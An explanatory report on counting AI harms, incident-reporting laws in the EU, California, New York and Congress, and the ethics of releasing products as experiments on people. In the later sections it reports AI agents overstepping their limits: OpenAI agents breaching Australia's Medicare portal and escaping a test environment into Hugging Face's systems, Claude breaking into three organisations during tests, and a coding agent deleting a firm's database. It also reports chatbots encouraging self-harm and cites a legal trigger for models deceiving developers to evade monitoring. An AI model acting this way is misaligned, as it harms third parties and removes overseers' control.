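The category "mitigating" may sound more reassuring than it should, because it includes driverless cars, which had more crashes in 2025 than in 2024. The researchers therefore advise reading each category alongside the estimates behind it.

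A source that misses most harms can still show how harm changes over time, provided it records the same share in each period. If it records 2% of harms in both years, each count is far too low, but the percentage change between them is correct. With news-based data the share probably doesn't stay the same, and the same objection applies to any trend taken directly from database entries.

Deliberate harm is especially difficult to measure because attackers do not report their failed attempts. The AIID had 13 entries matching deepfake investment scams in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Complaints to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation about all types of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. But nobody knows how many people the scammers approached, so the researchers called the trend unclassifiable, as they did for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. Misuse makes up 43% of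 the merged list, so the method works least well for a large share of the recorded incidents.

Some harms are too common for incident reports to measure. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using public surveys and data from the platforms, rather than incident reports, to measure non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

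### The case of chatbots and self-harm

In their main case study, the researchers ask in how many conversations in 2024 and in 2025 an American sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them.

A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides. It found 12 for 2025, which together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 described individual suicides, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The other three summarized a wider problem. Two of these account for the jump from two cases to more than 10,000. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerned an assessment of chatbot characters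 that seemed designed to promote harm. The number of users who show such signs is closer to a measure of exposure than a count of harmful replies.

The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. But after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

To estimate the real scale, the researchers used a figure from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all American chatbot users, whose number they put at about 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. That gives roughly 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.

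OpenAI had also published test results showing how often its models gave "undesired" replies in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers used these results to estimate that the default ChatGPT model gave such replies about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They assumed that other companies' chatbots performed similarly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
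|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so they classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. They also ran a simulation that allowed the estimate of harm to be wrong by a factor of two and the estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave 58.6% of the weight to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. Chatbots probably became safer per conversation while the number of harmful conversations grew, but the evidence for this is not strong.

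The estimate also depends heavily on data from one company, OpenAI. The exposure figure assumes that the share of users with such conversations stayed at 0.15% for two years and was the same on every platform. The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Platforms such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, are popular with teenagers and may respond quite differently. The estimate of millions could also be too high, because the tests used difficult conversations and models may handle easier ones better.

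The AIID's entries had little effect on the result, because a minimum of about 10,000 to 110,000 is little help in judging whether the true figure is near four million. The entries also couldn't be used to read a trend, since the researchers' procedure requires at least three full matches in each period and 2024 had two. They were more useful for showing what kinds of harm the question needed to cover.

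### Why companies hold back what they know

Developers could supply much better figures. Ezell and colleagues note that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data about incidents in their own systems, but while those records stay private, outsiders cannot analyse the incidents or hold anyone accountable. McGregor, who founded the AIID, expected companies and governments to contribute to a shared pool of incident data. Eight years after starting work on the database, he concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this has not happened as he hoped.

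McGregor's explanation centres on legal discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. An injured person has to prove that harm occurred to win damages. A frank internal report on what a chatbot did, why, and whom it hurt would help engineers prevent a repeat, but it would also help the injured person's lawyers. The companies that best understand a failure therefore have reason not to write it down. He thinks this pressure is growing as courts begin to treat software as a product that can be defective.

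Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes about model flaws. These contain some of the same information but don't describe anything as a harm or an incident. After a complaint that a chatbot "got the dose wrong", a company might correct the error without recording whether a patient took the wrong dose. Such a company could truthfully tell an outside researcher that it had no list of incidents.

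McGregor recommends that companies gather incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could make products safer, but it wouldn't add to the public count or warn other developers about to make the same mistake. It might also leave injured people with less evidence.

He argues from incentives and doesn't document particular companies suppressing records. There is some indirect evidence that companies say little. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings, the company responsible reported only 33 (1.7%) in those filings. But the filings are written for investors, and a single incident may be too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet. Companies mentioned the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society,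 such as disinformation. This is what one would expect if companies mainly disclose problems that could cost them money.

Organisations may have reasons besides fear of lawsuits for not reporting failures. Sidhu and colleagues point out that detailed logs raise privacy concerns because they may contain users' conversations. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of incident reporting for AI agents, adds that organisations may underreport because they fear exposing trade secrets and other intellectual property.

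### Whether blameless reporting could work

McGregor hopes AI companies will eventually adopt a blameless safety culture, in which people treat a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish someone. He credits this principle with making aviation's reporting systems work.

Aviation's confidential reporting system addresses pilots' fear of punishment by separating the people who receive reports from those who enforce the rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that NASA runs the system on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can describe the mistake to an agency that has no power over their licence. The report also notes that US aviation reporting offers limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to come forward.

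Such protection can exist alongside a legal duty to report. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires identifying details to be removed, and follows a "just culture", which generally spares people punishment for honest mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance, argues that it also matters to keep operators, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

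These examples show that blameless reporting is possible, but a pilot mainly fears a regulator, who can promise leniency. An AI company, on McGregor's account, fears lawsuits from the people it has harmed, and a regulator cannot waive their claims. Legislators could keep the reports out of court, but victims might then lose the best evidence of what went wrong. As a compromise, legislators could protect the report but leave the underlying logs open to discovery, though a company might then keep fewer logs.

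Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names may reveal little about who wrote it. But only a few companies run chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, and an account detailed enough to help engineers might identify the company. Confidential reporting may suit deployers better, because there are many more of them and several may have the same problem with a product.

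Near misses look like the most promising reports to collect first. Nobody has been hurt, so there is less to sue over, and the lesson may be just as useful. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although other high-risk industries do so routinely.

### A comparison with health care

Health care already has a confidential channel that could test the idea. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has accepted reports about faulty medical devices since 1972. It investigates each one, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a hazard. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded the service to cover AI tools explicitly, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. Like the incident databases, ECRI aims to spread lessons, but it also has clinicians and engineers who can investigate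 reports.

ECRI announced the expansion alongside a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The AI tools they encountered most often were scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

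The survey is too small to represent American health care, and people who worry about AI errors may have been more likely to answer. Readers also cannot calculate an error rate from it, because ECRI did not report how many outputs the respondents had seen.

Most respondents had professional responsibility for spotting risks, yet 35% were unsure whether they had met a misleading output. Confidentiality cannot solve this problem, because a scribe's note that leaves out a symptom can look complete to anyone who was not in the room. A promise not to punish anyone may persuade a nurse to report an error they have noticed, but someone has to compare the notes with the consultations to find the rest.

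## Legal duties to report failures, and who gets to know

Companies that fear lawsuits have little reason to report their failures voluntarily, so some governments now require them to. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring AI incident reports as of May 2026. Older American rules cover AI in cars and medical devices, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would set up a voluntary reporting system.

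| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No |
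| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | AI Office | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Only an anonymised yearly summary |
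| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours | State government | No |
| H.R. 9333 (a bill) | Anyone willing | Flaws, with or without harm | None | A national database | Still to be decided |
| US crash reporting | Makers and operators of cars with automated driving or driver assistance | Crashes above a set severity | 5 days for the worst; monthly for others | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Yes, with some details withheld |
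| US device reporting | Makers, importers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; for makers and importers, also dangerous malfunctions | Usually 30 days for makers; 10 working days for hospitals | Food and Drug Administration | Yes |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) to report a serious incident as soon as it finds a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table run from the day the developer learns of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that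 could obscure the cause. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

For medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a diagnostic tool injured a patient, the maker would report the injury under device law.

Lawyers could disagree about when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, in Chapter III of the Act, to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III. On a literal reading, then, the reporting duty began on 2 August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from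 Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for the reporting duty as well. The later dates make more practical sense, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and without them no system clearly falls under Article 73.

The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that in summer 2026 the final version had still not been published and several member states had not yet named the authorities that would supervise these systems.

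Even after the reporting duty takes effect, it may not cover the hiring filter that marks down one ethnic group without anyone noticing. The amended Act covers a system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly (systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030). A private employer could therefore keep using an old filter, and its developer would never have to report the discrimination. If the Act does cover the filter, the time limit for reporting starts only when somebody becomes aware of the discrimination.

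Article 72 comes closer to solving that problem because it requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, which might reveal such a pattern. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies a method for this analysis. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

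### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. It has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment didn't postpone it. The article requires these developers to report without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the details.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the reporting rules in the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. Their reports describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*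 gives a deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the report should also include any related patterns from the company's own monitoring, such as data on near misses.

Users have a small role in this. Companies that sign the code must give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents, but those reports go to the company. Anyone can also complain to the authorities that a company has broken the AI Act, and the 2026 amendment lets the AI Office use its investigative powers in response. But a complaint has to allege a breach of the law, and a user who has seen a chatbot give dangerous advice may not know whether that advice broke the law.

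None of the EU reports automatically become public. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine them.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

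- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

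"Catastrophic" here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot encouraging one user's suicide would almost certainly not qualify. The law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents directly to the state, but it exempts the reports from public-records requests.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similarly narrow. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The deadline therefore depends on when the company decides that an incident has occurred. A new state office, DIGIT, will monitor incidents and enforce the law.

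In the U.S. Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), or H.R. 9333, went to a House committee on 18 June 2026. Its lead sponsor, Deborah Ross, then offered a replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would create or adapt a national database of AI flaws and agree on common definitions with industry, researchers and civil society groups, but the bill imposes no duty on companies. It defines a flaw almost exactly as the FLARE-AI form does, so a report would not require harm or malice. NIST would have three years to report to Congress on how the programme was working.

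A stricter bill, H.R. 9477, would require companies to report incidents. It was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). According to PYMNTS, companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight. In the gravest cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours.

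### What crash and device reports have revealed

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators of automated cars to report crashes. Under its June 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report a crash if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. NHTSA publishes the data, although companies can ask it to withhold some details. Mengesha and colleagues used crash counts from these reports to estimate that driverless cars had become safer per mile.

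Compulsory reports can still leave out important facts. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian after another car knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Reporting duties also miss crashes that companies never detect. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it said that Tesla largely received data only from crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device. Airbags deploy in about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

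The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly avoids this problem by collecting reports from more sources. Device makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and patients and clinicians may report any problem with a device. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, but warns that they may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified and can't be used to calculate how often a device fails.

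In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined reports on about 950 AI devices in the FDA's MAUDE database and concluded that the system was inadequate for assessing their safety. MAUDE's forms are better suited to reporting a broken part than a model that becomes less accurate when a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data, since any single wrong reading may not look like a malfunction. AI scribes usually fall outside the FDA's device rules.

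### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

| Regime | Would it have required notice? |
|---|---|
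| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No. It covers high-risk systems and incidents inside the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Possibly, to the AI Office, within five days of OpenAI learning of it, if the Act covered the model and the breach was serious enough |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not, because nobody is known to have died or suffered injury. The rule on deception could apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself |
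| New York, RAISE Act | No. It starts in 2027 |
| H.R. 9333 | No. It is a bill, and reporting would be voluntary |
| H.R. 9477 | Possibly, if Congress had passed it, to the US Commerce Department within seven days |
| US crash and device reporting | No |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Reports go to the regulators who supervise the developer or the product, and a third party in another country depends on those regulators, or the company, to pass the news on. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that holds the data, but that organisation first has to know about the breach.

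The length of the delay also depends on when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, a five-day deadline would have passed by early July. If it discovered the breach during a later review of its records, the five days would have started then, and a report in September might have been on time.

In another breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July, the company's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI did not notice for a week, by which time the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. A duty to report that starts when the developer becomes aware of a failure would have begun only after Hugging Face had dealt with the attack.

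The EU has a stronger claim to a report in this case. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice. On the official's view, OpenAI should have reported the breach to the AI Office within days of discovering it. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because the reports are confidential.

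It is unclear whether the Medicare breach meets the same official's test, because an attack on an Australian portal may have no effect on the EU market, even if the same agent could have attacked a European one.

By mid-October 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later. Neither the EU's rules nor California's require companies to publish such cases individually, so the public learned more from OpenAI's disclosures than it would have from a confidential report. But the company chose which cases to publish, and 19 cases cannot show how often its agents misbehave.

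### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission is asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information it might otherwise have received in incident reports. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given the model real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. It wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether any affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since.

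On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

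The outcome of the inquiries may depend on the Act's exemption for research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks as well as report serious incidents, so a company could breach it even if it had no duty to report a particular attack.

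### How much the law should cover

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law covers too few systems. The law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. According to the paper, an agent's risk depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and what tools it has. A small model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a large one that only answers questions.

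Matias and Zhang also point to open models, whose weights anyone can download. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between machines) that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model usually cannot see what people do with it, so it has no incidents to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover every company that supplies or deploys a system. They also want reporting to be cheaper, with strong rules on conflicts of interest, because they believe the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

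The PocketOS case supports their argument. Nobody died when the coding agent deleted the firm's database, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so California's law would not have required Anthropic or Cursor's maker, Anysphere, to report it. The attacks on Medicare and Hugging Face came from one of the largest developers, so they are stronger evidence that the triggers are too narrow than that the law covers too few companies.

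Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, favors narrower rules that focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he warns that sweeping requirements would burden developers and deployers and might produce little useful information. He also says that incident reporting could lead to litigation, and that a proposal that created this risk would be unlikely to be implemented.

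His concern about volume is well founded. GPT-5.4 misused its browser tool as a calculator in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. If a law required a report for every failure, a service with that failure rate giving 10 million replies a day would have to file about 3,500 daily reports on that fault alone. A regulator with a small staff could easily miss a dangerous case among them.

Publishing an account of how an agent got past a company's defences may also help somebody repeat the attack before others have fixed the same weakness. H.R. 9333 leaves open when people should publicly disclose a flaw, and calls for NIST to support norms on this. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, argues for disclosure in the Bloomberg Government article, saying that when companies hide a breach, only the attackers know about it.

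The risk is a good reason to delay publication, but a weaker reason not to tell the victim. OpenAI could have told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in confidence, without explaining the method to anyone else.

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposes a compromise in which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The group argues that taking part would help a company in court by showing it had acted responsibly. Reporting the Medicare breach would probably still be voluntary, unless officials treated access to a health-data portal as disruption of critical infrastructure.

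Investigating agent incidents also requires different information from investigating most other failures. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Without these, a regulator might learn that an agent had entered a database but not whether it had misunderstood its task or followed malicious instructions on a web page. Providing records on request would probably cost less than filing a full report on every failure, since investigators would ask for them only in serious cases.

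Regulators could collect rates of frequent minor failures instead of individual reports. The FDA already accepts quarterly summaries of some device malfunctions. A chatbot company could report how many replies it gave and how many its monitors judged harmful, although the figure would depend on how well those monitors worked. This would suit services that companies run themselves, but nobody has a complete count of replies or failures for an open model running on thousands of private computers.

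## When releasing a product amounts to an experiment on people

Incident-reporting laws apply only after something has gone wrong, but medicine also has rules that apply earlier. A company normally needs approval from an ethics committee and the informed consent of each participant before it tries a new drug on people, while an AI company usually needs neither to try a new model on the public. Whether this difference is reasonable depends partly on what counts as an experiment.

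### Four ways to define an experiment

People who call a product release an experiment may mean that the developer intends to learn from it. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, treats an explicit aim of learning as part of any experiment. Others mean that nobody knows what harm the release might do. Statisticians usually use "experiment" for a study in which somebody assigns people to different conditions and compares the results.

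In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) offers a fourth definition, calling a technology experimental if people have not operated it enough to judge its risks and benefits from experience. By this definition, a new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but Google Glass was when it first appeared.

| Kind of release | Does the developer intend to learn? | Is the harm uncertain? | Does the developer assign people to conditions? | Is operating experience limited? |
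|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Yes | Hardly, for a button's colour; very, for a new model | Yes, at random | Depends on the change |
| Opt-in beta | Yes | Usually | No, people volunteer | Yes |
| Staged rollout | Partly, to find faults | Somewhat | Yes, but mainly to decide who goes first | At first |
| Unannounced model update | Not necessarily | Often | No, if everyone gets it | Yes, for the new version |
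| Driverless car on a public road | Yes during trials, partly afterwards | Yes | No | Less on familiar streets than on new kinds of road |

*Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on experiments and new technologies, cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between epistemic experiments, which investigate how something works, and action-guiding ones, which investigate whether an intervention gets the desired result. The A/B test comes closest to a laboratory experiment, but most A/B tests are action-guiding, because the developer wants to know which version to keep and may not care why people prefer it.

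An unannounced update may not be an experiment in either sense. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it quietly reduced the model's performance for customers building their own AI software or hardware. After complaints, the company said it would at least tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. The official aim was to stop rivals and foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their own technology, not to learn anything. A customer whose project suffered would still have had trouble working out why.

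Random assignment is a poor guide to how much danger people face. If a new version of a chatbot is harmful, an A/B test that gives it to 1% of users will harm about a hundredth as many people as releasing it to everyone. The test is safer only if the developer measures the harm and acts on it. Only the A/B test is an experiment in the statistical sense, so a rule that required consent just for random assignment would discourage the safer choice. Uncertainty about harm and limited operating experience are better reasons than random assignment to demand safeguards.

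### Research ethics and the Common Rule

American research ethics developed largely in response to abuse. In 1972 the press revealed that US government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades in order to study the disease. Congress set up a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 bases research on people on three principles:

- Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and protecting those who are less able to decide, such as children. Valid consent requires information, comprehension and a free choice.
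- Beneficence means maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Researchers shouldn't choose people simply because they are easy to reach or to manipulate.

The Belmont Report also distinguishes research from ordinary practice. A doctor who tries an untested treatment to help a patient is not automatically doing research. But the report calls for formal study of radically new procedures at an early stage. Applied to AI, this standard would exempt most routine updates but require formal study of, for example, the first agent that can spend a customer's money.

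The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, puts these principles into practice, but it covers mainly research that a federal agency conducts or funds. A company that pays for its own A/B test is therefore outside the rule. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so a test meant only to choose between two versions of a product arguably does not count as research. However, the Food and Drug Administration regulates trials of drugs and medical devices whoever pays for them, and Maryland extends the Common Rule to all research on people in the state.

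The Common Rule would not require consent for every A/B test even if it applied to companies. An ethics committee can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. A comparison of two page layouts would easily qualify, but a comparison of two chatbots that suicidal people confide in might not. For low-risk tests, the exemption for companies therefore mainly removes the independent review of whether the risk really is low.

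Some companies review such work themselves. Anthropic describes a pilot in which outside researchers used one of its tools to study what people do with Claude. Stanford and Oxford each received an analysis of about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and the evaluation group METR received one of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams checked the plans against the standards the company applies to its own research. The pilot excluded data from business customers and developers who build on Claude. It did not change what users saw, so it was not an experiment on them, but it shows that a company can decide which of its customers outsiders may study.

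### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute over a company's experiment concerns a study of 689,003 Facebook users in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, tested whether people's moods spread through what they read online. For a week, Facebook randomly hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts without regard to their emotional content.

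People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. These effects were tiny (at most about 0.02 standard deviations), and word counts are a rough measure of mood. But a few vulnerable people could have been affected more than the average, and the researchers did not screen for them.

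The paper caused an outcry when it was published in June 2014. It stated that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy. Forbes then reported that the policy hadn't mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, apologised for the way the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. The journal's editors published a statement of concern about consent and the chance to opt out, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the Common Rule. Cornell University, where his two co-authors had worked on the study, had decided that its own ethics review did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment.

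The critics paid less attention to how ordinary the method was. Schaer (2017), in *Living Labs*, notes that nearly every commercial platform runs online experiments. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and there was no public evidence of how those choices affected their moods. Facebook could have made the same change for everyone, without a control group or a paper, and probably few people would have noticed.

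### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

Psychologists have since tested whether people dislike experiments as such. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from catheters. Some participants judged a plan to print safety steps on doctors' badges, others a plan to put them on posters, and others a plan to assign patients randomly to one or the other and compare the results.

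Participants often rated the experiment as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone without a test. The same pattern appeared across nine topics, including the design of driverless cars, and was as strong among people with more education and scientific knowledge. Some participants seemed to think that a policy for half the population needed consent but a policy for everyone did not. Others thought that experts should already know what works. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

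Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn disagreed. In *Critical Condition* (2020), they report six studies in which people judged either a company's policies or an experiment that compared them. When participants found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they disliked the experiment less than that policy.

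They also argued, in *The Minimum Mean Paradox* (2019), that the averages in Meyer and colleagues' studies could create an apparent dislike of experiments where none exists. Suppose people rate an experiment exactly as highly as whichever of its two policies they like less, and they disagree about which one that is. On a five-point scale, the ratings might look like this:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
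|---|---|---|---|
| Half the participants | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The other half | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the example, the experiment's average rating is lower than either policy's, even though everyone likes the experiment at least as much as the policy they like less. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to ask the same people about both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), who included several of the original team, did this in five studies with 1,955 participants, published as *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare*. Many participants still disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies.

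Some people therefore do object to experiments themselves, though Mislavsky and his colleagues are probably right that much of the anger at companies is about the policies they test. Facebook's study fits their explanation well, since many people would dislike a policy of hiding friends' cheerful posts even if it applied to everyone. The studies of people's objections all used imagined scenarios, and a participant's disapproval does not prove that an experiment is wrong. But a company that reads the results cynically might conclude that releasing a change to everyone will attract less criticism than testing it first.

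### Conditions for a responsible release

Van de Poel avoids this problem by applying the same conditions to any technology that people have little experience using, whether or not anyone runs a controlled test. He started from medical ethics, sorting the provisions of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule by the moral principle behind each. He then adapted them into 16 conditions for technology.

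| Aim | Conditions | A difficult case for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first; monitor, while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience | Nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded |
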